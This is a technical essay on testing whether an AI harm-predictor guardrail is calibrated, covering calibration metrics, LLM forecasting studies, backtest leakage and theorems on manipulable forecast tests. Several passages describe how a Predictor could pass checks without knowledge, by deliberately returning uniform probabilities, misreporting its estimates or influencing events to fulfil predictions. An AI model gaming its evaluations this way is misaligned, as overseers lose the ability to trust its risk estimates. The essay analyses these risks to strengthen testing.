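Most machine-learning papers report the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average of |f − r|. A network may give a different forecast for almost every query, so testers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts.

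An average over all queries can hide the error that matters most for a guardrail. Suppose the Predictor is perfectly calibrated on 98% of queries but gives a 0.02 probability of harm for the other 2%, when harm actually follows 40% of them. Its ECE is at most 0.02 × 0.38 = 0.0076, which most testers would consider excellent.

Errors inside a bin can also cancel. If a predictor returns 0.12 for events that never happen and 0.18 for an equal number of events that happen 30% of the time, the bin from 0.1 to 0.2 has an average forecast of 0.15 and a frequency of 15%, so its measured error is 0. Kumar and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, binning never raises the measured error and often lowers it. They also show that any choice of bins can give a measured error of 0 when the true error is at least 0.49. On an image classifier, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer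 bins gave at least twice that.

With few outcomes, the bias goes the other way, because chance creates gaps even for a perfect forecaster. If 300 forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have an ECE of about 0.06 on average. For the squared error, Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology. Where a predictor returned the value v for n_v queries and a share ȳ of those events happened, they replace (v − ȳ)² with

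(v − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n_v − 1).

The subtracted term estimates how much of the gap is due to chance. For a predictor with B possible answers, subtracting it makes the number of outcomes needed roughly proportional to √B instead of B.

Błasiok and colleagues point out a more basic fault, which is that a tiny change in predictions can change the ECE greatly. Suppose that half of all actions are always harmful and the other half never are. A predictor that returns 0.5 for every action is calibrated and has an ECE of 0. If it instead returns 0.501 for the harmful actions and 0.499 for the harmless ones, its ECE rises to 0.499, even though each answer has moved only 0.001 closer to the truth. With equal-width bins, the measured error of this second predictor is about 0 if the number of bins is odd and about 0.5 if it is even.

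They therefore define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change that would make a predictor calibrated:

d(f) = min_g E|f(x) − g(x)|, where g ranges over all calibrated predictors.

In the example, d is only 0.001. Like the arbitrage profit, which measures the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, d is a distance to the nearest ideal. A tester who sees only forecasts and outcomes can't determine d exactly. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the best possible measure is accurate only up to a square, so it may not distinguish a distance of 0.1 from one of about 0.01. For testers who want to keep using bins, they suggest getting an upper bound on d by shifting all the bin boundaries together by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result.

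Even with access to the queries, the exact distance is impractical to compute. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it is NP-hard in general. The number of outcomes needed to estimate d also grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible queries. For questions in natural language, that is far too many outcomes to collect.

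### Calibration within groups

The predictor that returned 0.1 for every action was calibrated overall but wrong about both groups of actions. Multicalibration requires calibration inside every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Roughly, for each group S and each value v that the predictor returns,

|E[y − v | f(x) = v and x is in S]| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that an efficient algorithm can achieve this for any collection of large groups. The resulting predictor is only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

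Correcting a violation also improves accuracy. In the example, the predictor gives each of the 200 risky actions a 0.1 probability of harm, but half of them do harm. Raising these estimates to 0.5 lowers the Brier score by 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.032. Lowering the estimates for the other 800 actions to 0 lowers it by another 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008. After both changes, the predictor matches P_n.

With the right collection of groups, multicalibration therefore guarantees the best possible squared error. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) cites a proof by other researchers that this happens exactly when the groups satisfy a "weak learning" condition. Loosely, this means that any predictor that could be improved has a detectable error in at least one group. Computer scientists call the resulting predictor Bayes-optimal, meaning that it matches the real frequencies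 in P*, not the posterior P_n. Groups that a tester picks for practical reasons, such as the type of software an action affects, usually come with no such guarantee. The 2017 theorem also covers only large groups, and seriously dangerous actions may be a tiny share of all queries.

Language models' calibration errors differ between groups of questions. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang and Ni, 2026) tested 15 ways of estimating a model's confidence on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of correct answers to a question rose, the models were right more often, but their estimated confidence fell. Many of the methods lower the confidence estimate when repeated answers disagree, and a model that can produce several correct answers will often give different ones. The problem was worse for larger models, which can produce more of the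 correct answers. A test that mixes such questions with harder ones could find good calibration overall because underconfidence on the first kind offsets overconfidence on the second.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose the Predictor gives 200 actions a harm probability of 5%, and it is right. About 10 of them will do harm, with a standard error in the observed rate of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points.

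Suppose the Predictor estimates a 5% risk of harm for each of 200 actions. If the real risk is 8%, about 16 will do harm. The difference of 3 points is only two standard errors. A tester who rejects the estimate after seeing 16 or more harmful actions will wrongly reject a correct Predictor about 4% of the time, which is acceptable, but will miss a real risk of 8% almost half the time. To keep both error rates near 5%, the tester needs about 720 outcomes for the 5% estimate alone.

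Testing multicalibration takes many more outcomes. With 20 groups and ten bins there are 200 combinations, and each needs hundreds of outcomes, although one outcome can count towards several overlapping groups. If the tester uses a 5% significance level for each combination, about ten will fail by chance even if the Predictor is perfectly calibrated in all of them.

These calculations assume that outcomes are independent. Suppose the 200 actions come from 20 software projects with ten actions each, and outcomes within a project have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the observed rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the 200 outcomes carry as much information as 54 independent ones. The standard error doubles to 3 points, which is too large to distinguish 5% from 8%. Testing probabilities below one in a thousand would require far larger samples.

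### How well calibrated language models are

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that large models with up to 52 billion parameters were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The study predates recent reasoning models and measured confidence by the probability a model gave to each answer.

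Results for newer models depend heavily on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated confidence in their answers averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions, as people tend to be.

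One of their tests, LifeEval, avoids the problem of sample size because the true probabilities are known. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the correct probability for each guess. The models' estimates of being within one year averaged 34.2%, but the correct figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, and the correct figure was 92.0%. Both averages were too close to 50%, which resembles the pattern in coherence experiments.

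The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six others, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. They also gave more precise numbers, with 61% of their answers being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the other models. A guardrail that can only output 0% or 5% is of little use for comparing small risks. However, life expectancy is a familiar subject with published tables that may have been in the models' training data, so good results on LifeEval may not carry over to unfamiliar harms.

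*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) instead used 300 questions about real events from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The last column adds the standard error that chance alone would produce if the forecasts were correct and the events independent.

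| Average forecast | Share that happened | Number of forecasts | Standard error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 19.4% | 36 | 3.8 points |
| 15.1% | 18.8% | 32 | 6.3 |
| 24.8% | 33.3% | 42 | 6.7 |
| 35.9% | 35.5% | 31 | 8.6 |
| 43.9% | 33.3% | 36 | 8.3 |
| 56.6% | 35.3% | 34 | 8.5 |
| 64.1% | 72.4% | 29 | 8.9 |
| 75.1% | 54.2% | 24 | 8.8 |
| 85.4% | 68.8% | 16 | 8.8 |
| 94.6% | 70.0% | 20 | 5.1 |

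The overall ECE was 0.120, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have got about half of that by chance. The clearest errors are at the two ends of the scale. Events that Claude considered about 5% likely happened in 7 of 36 cases, which would be very unlikely if the estimates were right. The sample is too small to determine the real rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. Errors at the low end are more worrying for a guardrail, because the guardrail would allow every action with an estimate of 5%.

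Nel's figures for the other four models are harder to trust. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions, while its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time. It was probably reporting confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. Its ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five, is therefore likely to be an artefact, as is Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning made calibration worse. GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 80%, so a fairer estimate of its overconfidence is about 15 points. Some of Claude's high forecasts may also be confidence in its chosen answer, but its low ones probably aren't, because such confidence would rarely be below 50%.

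Live tests, in which models forecast events that have not yet happened, give a better picture. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22 for models on prediction-market questions, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The best models scored about as well as the market, and every model in the comparison had a lower ECE than the market. So overconfidence isn't universal, and it may depend on the questions and the prompt as much as on the model. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four frontier models with the betting market on all 104 matches, and none had a better Brier score than the market. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, so they would have added little as independent checks on each other.

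The best-known live test is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

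These scores measure overall accuracy, not calibration, and some of the accuracy may come from market prices. About half of ForecastBench's score comes from questions on prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 did worse than that price on market questions, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore look well calibrated by copying the market, but it couldn't do this for questions that have no market, such as whether a clean-up script will lose customer records.

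Training also affects calibration. Developers commonly improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it penalises a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. When *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied such training to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the model's average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but the model became overconfident even when it was wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a similar problem with coding tasks, where stated confidences cluster on the same few values for correct and incorrect answers.

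This is consistent with the good results of reasoning models on LifeEval, since reasoning at run time can help a model calculate a probability even if a reward for correct answers can teach it to sound certain. LawZero plans to train the Predictor towards posterior probabilities instead, which should remove this cause of overconfidence, though a network that falls short of its target may be overconfident for other reasons.

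### Leaked answers and unrepresentative questions

Live tests are slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model answers questions about past events as if it did not know what happened. The answers can leak in several ways:

- **Through the choice of questions.** Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 using the question, supposedly from 2021, of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the tester already has the answer can deduce that it is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another allowed such a deduction.
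- **Through search.** Search engines often date pages wrongly. They also rank old pages using later knowledge. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about US politics, although the date only acquired that meaning in 2021.
- **Through training data.** Developers publish a date when a model's training data ends, but models sometimes know about later events.

Even partial leakage can have a large effect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

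forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

The error is multiplied by 1 − w, so the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². With w = 0.5, the leaked signal cuts the score by 75%.

Under the same formula, leakage could make a dangerous guardrail look safe. Suppose the Predictor's estimate without leakage is 0.02 for every action in a set, and 20% of the actions cause harm. With w = 0.5, its backtest estimates become 0.51 for the harmful actions and 0.01 for the rest. In the backtest, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. New actions of this kind have no outcomes to leak, so their estimates would be 0.02 and the guardrail would allow them all, including the harmful ones.

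The usual check for leakage is to see whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after the end of their training data. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, but four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models legitimately know more about events close to the end of their training data, and this produces the same pattern of results as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes can separate the two without further assumptions. Testers can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff date, or compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. Both methods detected leakage that the researchers had planted in test models.

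Testers therefore have to choose between many questions with possible leakage and few questions without it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published claims, describes one system with a backtest Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Leakage affected 1.65% of its search results. Its live test had 64 questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

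Even a clean test may be poor evidence of calibration on the questions that matter, because its own questions can be narrow. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. Prediction markets have a disproportionate number of questions about sport, US politics and cryptocurrency. Calibration on these subjects is only weak evidence of calibration on what an unfamiliar script will do. Picking the best of many forecasters adds another bias. One election result can affect many questions, so the winner may be a forecaster that bet everything on that result and was lucky.

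When a guardrail is tested in normal use, nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have done harm. If the guardrail blocks every action with an estimated probability of harm of 0.2 or more, testers see outcomes only for estimates below 0.2. Those outcomes would still be valuable, because they show how often the guardrail allows harmful actions, but they can't show how many harmless actions it blocks.

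### Outcomes test the distance to P*

Outcomes come from the world, so they test the approximation gap and the error in P_n together:

Q − P* = (Q − P_n) + (P_n − P*).

Suppose P_n gives each of 200 actions a 0.05 probability of harm when the real risk is 0.2. A Predictor that copies P_n exactly will look badly miscalibrated, because about 40 actions will cause harm instead of the expected 10. A Predictor that misreports P_n's estimate as 0.2 will look perfectly calibrated.

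An operator cares about P*, because actual harm depends on it, and a guardrail that fails this test is unsafe whatever the cause. But a failure doesn't refute LawZero's accuracy argument, which only concerns the distance to P_n. Developers can get some evidence about the cause by repeating the test with more training or more sampling at run time. If the error shrinks, the approximation gap was probably part of the cause. If it stays the same, the prior or the data may be responsible, although the network could also have a limitation that extra computing doesn't fix.

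The design also limits how developers may use the results. Bengio and colleagues rule out using errors after deployment to choose between versions of the Predictor, because this could favour versions that influence events to make their predictions come true. Developers may instead add the observed outcomes to the data for a later training run. They could also fit a correction curve to the Predictor's answers, as is common with other networks. But where P_n is miscalibrated, the correction would move the answers away from P_n, and it could also make them incoherent. For example, if the curve raises 0.05 to 0.2 and leaves 0.95 unchanged, the probabilities of harm and no harm add up to 1.15.

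## What a finite test can prove about a forecaster

A forecaster may pass a calibration test because it knows something about the world, or because it has found a way to pass without knowing anything. Since the 1980s, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about when a test can distinguish these cases. Many of these theorems are discouraging, but several of them assume that the forecaster chooses its answers in order to pass, which the Predictor is not supposed to do.

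### A Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In 1982, Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, sees the weather, and then forecasts again. A tester selects some of the days by any rule that uses only information available the day before, such as "days with a forecast near 30%". Among the selected days up to day k, let p_k be the share on which it rained and π_k the average forecast. Dawid proved that if the tester never stops selecting days, a coherent forecaster must give probability 1 to the statement that

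p_k − π_k → 0.

A coherent forecaster must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. The proof uses the martingale property, which here means that, according to the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error averages zero given everything known the day before. The errors on the selected days therefore tend to cancel, and their average shrinks to zero.

The theorem concerns the forecaster's beliefs, which may bear little relation to the actual weather. In a comment on the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects a perfect record.

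Dawid found the result troubling. A coherent forecaster has to regard its own long-run miscalibration as impossible, however bad its record so far, and it becomes incoherent if it corrects its forecasts because of that record. He thought this dilemma harmless for a constructed statistical system, because its users can modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. The Predictor is such a system, but the theorem still means that P_n can't be relied on to reveal its own miscalibration, so a tester has to check for it.

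The forecaster in the theorem learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under a further condition. Suppose P_n gives a probability of 0.1 that a software library has a flaw that makes every script using it destructive. It then gives each of 1,000 such scripts a 0.1 probability of being destructive, although either all of them are or none are. A Predictor that matched P_n exactly and saw no outcomes while answering the 1,000 queries would look badly miscalibrated if the flaw was real. If each query's context included the earlier outcomes, the first outcome would show whether the flaw was real, and the other 999 answers would be close to 0 or 1.

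### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be certain that it is calibrated and still be wrong. Oakes (1985) showed that any fixed forecasting rule is miscalibrated in some possible world. In his construction, the real chance of rain is 60% whenever the rule gives 10%, and 10% whenever it gives 90%.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can escape this problem by randomising. The paper treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster may not randomise, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster draws each forecast at random, and the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the draw, the forecaster can guarantee good calibration whatever the opponent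 does.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof. Suppose the game lasts T days and the forecaster may use N evenly spaced probabilities. If it knew the opponent's strategy, it could calculate the real chance of rain each day and announce the nearest allowed value. Rounding would then add at most 1/(2N) to its calibration error, and chance would add at most ½√(N/T) on average:

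expected calibration error ≤ 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T).

When T is N³, the two terms add up to 1/N, so for every strategy of the opponent, the forecaster has a reply with an expected error of at most 1/N. By the minimax theorem, a single randomised strategy therefore guarantees the same bound against every opponent, even if the forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy. With N = 10, a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can guarantee an expected error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 days. Lowering the bound to 0.01 with this proof requires a million days.

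Hart reports that Foster and Vohra took seven years to get the result published, partly because several journals rejected it on the grounds that it "cannot be true". Hart's proof shows only that the strategy exists, but other researchers have constructed explicit strategies.

The forecaster in this proof needs no information about the weather except its own record. An informed forecaster can also manipulate its record. An AI that knew which actions were harmful could deliberately return 0.1 for every action, as the earlier predictor did, and look just as well calibrated.

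### From calibration to every finite test

A better test might catch such forecasters. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who always says 50%. Checking odd and even days separately would catch the second forecaster.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that no finite list of extra checks can, in general, stop a forecaster from passing without knowing the process that produces the outcomes. The theorem covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and passes correct forecasts with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the process. For every such test, some randomised forecasting strategy passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. A forecaster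 who knew the process could pass with that probability by reporting the correct probabilities, so by the minimax theorem a single randomised strategy can do the same against all processes.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test, sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and has unlimited computing power. The forecaster is ignorant only at the start, which makes the theorem a little less damaging than it first appears. To pass a test that checks odd and even days separately, the forecaster has to learn the alternating pattern from the outcomes. Passing therefore shows that the forecasts met that test's standards on that sequence, but not that the forecaster knew anything in advance or will do well on other questions.

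Shmaya extended the result to practically any test that compares forecasts with outcomes, even one that uses infinitely many of both. Some tests can't be passed by an ignorant forecaster, but Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that such tests must use the forecasts the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently. A tester can't easily get these forecasts from a human weather forecaster, but could ask the Predictor for them by changing the context of a query.

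Suppose an expert must hand over a complete theory, with a probability for every possible sequence, before any data arrive. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that even this doesn't let a tester reliably detect an ignorant expert within a fixed period. For any test that accepts the true theory with high probability, and any number of periods m, an ignorant expert can draw a theory at random so that it will probably survive the first m periods, whatever the data. Choosing the test at random doesn't help if the expert knows the probability of each test being chosen.

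### Escapes from the theorem

Stewart notes that results of this type usually require that an expert who knows the true process can pass, whatever that process is. A tester who can rule out some processes may do better. In the simplest example from Olszewski and Sandroni, only two theories are possible, and they predict clearly different data. An expert who knows which theory is true will pass with high probability. An ignorant expert has to guess, and for at least one of the theories will guess right at most half the time.

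The minimax argument fails here because the opponent can toss a coin to decide which theory will be true. The correct forecast is then a mixture of the two theories, which the rules don't allow the expert to announce. If the permitted class contains all mixtures of its members, the impossibility result generally survives. One such class is the set of all processes in which the order of the outcomes doesn't matter.

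Another option is to compare forecasters. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a cross-calibration test by Feinberg and Stewart, which checks each expert's calibration on the days when the experts give a particular combination of forecasts. In the alternating-weather example, it always rains on days when the first expert says 100% and the second says 50%, so the second fails. A developer could use this test on two separately trained Predictors without first identifying the feature that distinguishes the days, but it would not reveal an error that both share.

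Limits on a forecaster's computing power offer a third way to prevent Sandroni's trick. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows that the trick doesn't work against a test that is sufficiently more complex than the forecaster. A tester with enough computing power to simulate the forecaster can find a sequence in which the forecaster gives every outcome a probability of at most one half. The forecaster therefore gives a sequence of 20 such outcomes a probability of less than one in a million. If the sequence then occurs, the test fails any forecaster who gave it a very low probability. Correct forecasts rarely fail, because a sequence with a very low real probability rarely occurs.

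Fortnow and Vohra's second test is more interesting because testers of a large AI system may well have less computing power than the system. The test reads the outcomes as digits encoding a number followed by a list of possible prime factors, such as 91, 13 and 7. The forecaster fails only if the list is the correct factorisation and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave that list a probability below ε. Each number has only one correct factorisation, so correct forecasts fail with probability less than ε. But an ignorant forecaster has to allow for a world that always produces the right factors. It can pass reliably only by giving those factors a probability of at least ε, and anyone could then factor the number by drawing about 1/ε samples from its forecasts.

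The test runs quickly because multiplying the factors is easy. Fortnow and Vohra give another test that runs just as quickly, but a forecaster with no knowledge of the process could pass it only by solving the hardest problems in PSPACE, a class that includes all of NP. They conclude that Sandroni's theorem probably has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. This seems right for tests built around hard computations, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass the ordinary calibration test by using known explicit strategies.

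### Passing every test in a class

*Outcome Indistinguishability* reverses the problem. Its authors, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), fix a class of tests in advance and look for a predictor that survives all of them. Suppose an auditor receives a record of an action and its outcome. The outcome is either the real one or one that a computer drew at random using the predictor's probability. The predictor is outcome-indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test A in the class satisfies

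|Pr[A accepts a real record] − Pr[A accepts a simulated record]| ≤ ε.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for an auditor. At the first level, the auditor sees only the actions and outcomes. At the second, which is equivalent to multicalibration, the auditor also sees the predictions. At the third, the auditor can query the predictor about other actions, and at the fourth, the auditor can read its code.

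Some predictor passes at every level. The construction starts from any predictor and searches the class for a test that can distinguish real records from simulated ones. It uses that test to correct the predictor, then searches again. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds. If the tests are circuits of size s, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² can pass the first two levels, however complicated the world is.

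A predictor can pass every efficient test and still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a world in which half of all events are certain and half are impossible, but no efficient procedure can tell which are which. A predictor that always returns 0.5 would pass every such test.

The same could happen with scripts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scripts contain scrambled code that deletes customer records, and no feasible computation can identify them. P_n includes every logical deduction, so it gives those scripts a harm probability of 1 and the others 0. A Predictor that returns 0.1 for all of them would pass every feasible test of its predictions against outcomes, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would let every script run. No tester could expose this fault by finding the right feature, as one could with the earlier predictor that returned 0.1 for every action. No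 practical Predictor could do better either, so the remedy would have to be a stricter guardrail, such as one that blocks scrambled code.

A predictor can meet the conditions for a certificate at ε = 0.01 and still be wrong about every dangerous action, if such actions are rare enough. LawZero's error bound has the same limitation. Lowering ε to 0.0001 would help, but it would multiply the bound on the predictor's size by 10,000.

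Some tests are much stronger when an auditor can query the predictor, because the auditor can use its answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. Dwork and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computational complexity (BPP ≠ PSPACE), that some worlds have efficient tests of this kind that no efficient predictor can pass. They argue that auditors of risk-prediction algorithms should at least be able to query them, not just see past predictions. The same argument applies to the Predictor, and consistency checks already depend on being able to query it.

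### Logical induction

De Finetti's theorem sets too strict a standard for a forecaster with limited computing power, because a bettor who knows one mathematical fact that the forecaster has not worked out may be able to make a sure profit. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) therefore protect the forecaster only against bettors who also have limited computing power.

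"Logical Induction" treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a logical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and a slow process publishes proofs over time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit.

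Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor that a computer can run. Each day, the algorithm takes a growing list of traders, gives each a budget, combines them into one fund, and sets prices at which the fund can make almost no profit. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the price. For example, a trader that would buy at 0.3 and sell at 0.7 does neither at some price in between.

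This condition implies, among other things, that the prices converge, the limiting prices are coherent, and the forecaster is calibrated in the long run. The forecaster can also learn patterns before it sees the proofs. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular distant digit being 7.

A user can't tell from this when to trust a particular answer, because the condition rules out only unlimited profits. Suppose we replace a logical inductor's price for some true statement with 0.01 on each of the first million days. Traders can make only a finite profit from those days, so the altered sequence is still a logical inductor. So for any statement and any date, some logical inductor is still badly wrong about that statement on that date.

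It is also impossible to compute, for a particular logical inductor and for every statement and every ε, a day after which the statement's price will stay above 1 − ε if the statement is provable. If a computer could do this, a program could determine whether any given statement is provable, which is known to be impossible. The program would search for a proof while checking whether the price was ever at or below 1 − ε after the day calculated for that ε. It would eventually find either a proof or, if the statement was unprovable, such a price, because the price of an unprovable statement converges to a number below 1.

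This argument doesn't rule out deadlines for narrower sets of questions, such as those a computer can settle in a million steps. But Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical", with poor bounds on how fast it converges. LawZero's accuracy argument is similarly limited because it gives no rate of convergence.

### Tests by betting

Betting can also provide a practical test with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of forecasts. Vovk, in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, describes this as gambling against the forecaster. A tester starts with $1, bets at the forecaster's stated odds, and never stakes more than it has. If the forecasts are correct, every bet is fair, so the tester's expected wealth never rises above $1. *Predictions as statements and decisions* uses the same condition to define a test in general as a function whose expected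 value under the forecast is at most 1.

Suppose the tester stops and rejects the forecaster when the tester's wealth reaches $20. If the forecasts are correct, this happens with probability at most 1/20, because a higher probability would raise the tester's expected wealth above the initial $1. The limit holds however long the test runs and however often the tester looks at the results. By contrast, a tester who repeats an ordinary test at the 5% level after every outcome will eventually reject even a correct forecaster.

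If the forecaster gives an event probability p and the tester suspects that the real probability is q, the tester can place a bet that multiplies its wealth by

q/p if the event happens, and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

For example, suppose the Predictor estimates a 5% risk of harm for each action and the tester suspects 8%. Each harmful action multiplies the tester's wealth by 1.6, and each harmless one by about 0.97. If the real risk is 8%, the wealth reaches $20 after roughly 400 outcomes on average, though an unlucky run can take much longer. The earlier test with a fixed sample needed about 720 outcomes. The betting test detects large errors much faster. If the Predictor estimates a 2% risk and the tester correctly suspects 40%, each harmful action multiplies the wealth by 20, and the test usually ends after a few actions.

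A tester with many suspicions can split the dollar among them. With 200 combinations of group and forecast, each bet starts with half a cent and must grow 4,000-fold to reach $20 by itself. Because winnings compound, this takes only about 2.8 times as much evidence as growing 20-fold. The chance of wrongly rejecting a correct forecaster is still at most 5% across all 200 bets.

These guarantees require each forecast to take account of the earlier outcomes. In the example of the flawed library, a frozen Predictor would keep answering 0.1 after the first script had destroyed records. A tester who then staked everything on the next two scripts would multiply their wealth by 100, even if every answer matched P_n for the context the Predictor had received. The tester should therefore add the earlier outcomes to the context of each new query.

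A tester that fails to make money has ruled out only the errors it bet on. Moreover, if the stakes change continuously with the price, a strategic forecaster that knows the tester's strategy can always announce a probability at which the tester cannot gain. Logical inductors use the same method.

### Which results apply to a fixed Predictor

The theorems of Foster and Vohra and of Sandroni concern forecasters that choose their answers to pass a test. If developers freeze the Predictor's weights before a tester draws new questions at random from the deployment-query distribution, the Predictor can't adjust its answers to improve its record. Its calibration error on that distribution is then a fixed number, which the tester can estimate from enough independent outcomes. The theorems are therefore no reason to dismiss a good result from such a test.

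Freezing the weights isn't enough if the developers already knew the test. The ignorant expert in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* also commits to a theory before any data arrive, and it passes because it picks that theory at random, using a method designed around the test. Training could have a similar effect without the Predictor intending it. If developers train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a known set of questions, its score partly reflects the selection, so the final test needs fresh questions. If a Predictor's errors were coordinated to achieve some effect, it would be strategic in the full sense, and a good record would be much weaker evidence.

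The results on outcome indistinguishability and logical induction hold whether or not the Predictor is strategic. Even an honest Predictor can pass every feasible test and still be far from P_n on questions that are too hard to compute, and a proof that it converges doesn't establish how close it has come. Dawid's theorem applies to P_n, and to a fixed Predictor only to the extent that it matches P_n and receives earlier outcomes in its context. Under those conditions, a betting test that reaches $20 is strong evidence against any forecaster, strategic or not, though like other tests against outcomes it can't identify the cause of the error.

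## Comparison with posteriors that can be computed exactly

A test against outcomes can't separate the approximation gap from errors in P_n. To measure the gap alone, testers need questions for which P_n is known. They usually build a small artificial world with a prior simple enough for exact calculation, train a network on data from that world, and compare its answers with the exact ones.

A coin is the simplest such world. Suppose the prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the coin lands heads in 9 of 10 tosses. The exact probability of heads on the next toss is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83, so a predictor that always returns 0.5 is off by 0.33. Yet that predictor is perfectly calibrated on average over all possible data, because if a tester draws many coins from the prior and tosses each eleven times, about half of the eleventh tosses will land heads.

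Most models that scientists use have no exact posterior, even when the prior is fully specified. Statisticians have therefore developed tests that require only simulating data from the prior. The standard versions of these tests can miss the same error.

### Simulation-based calibration

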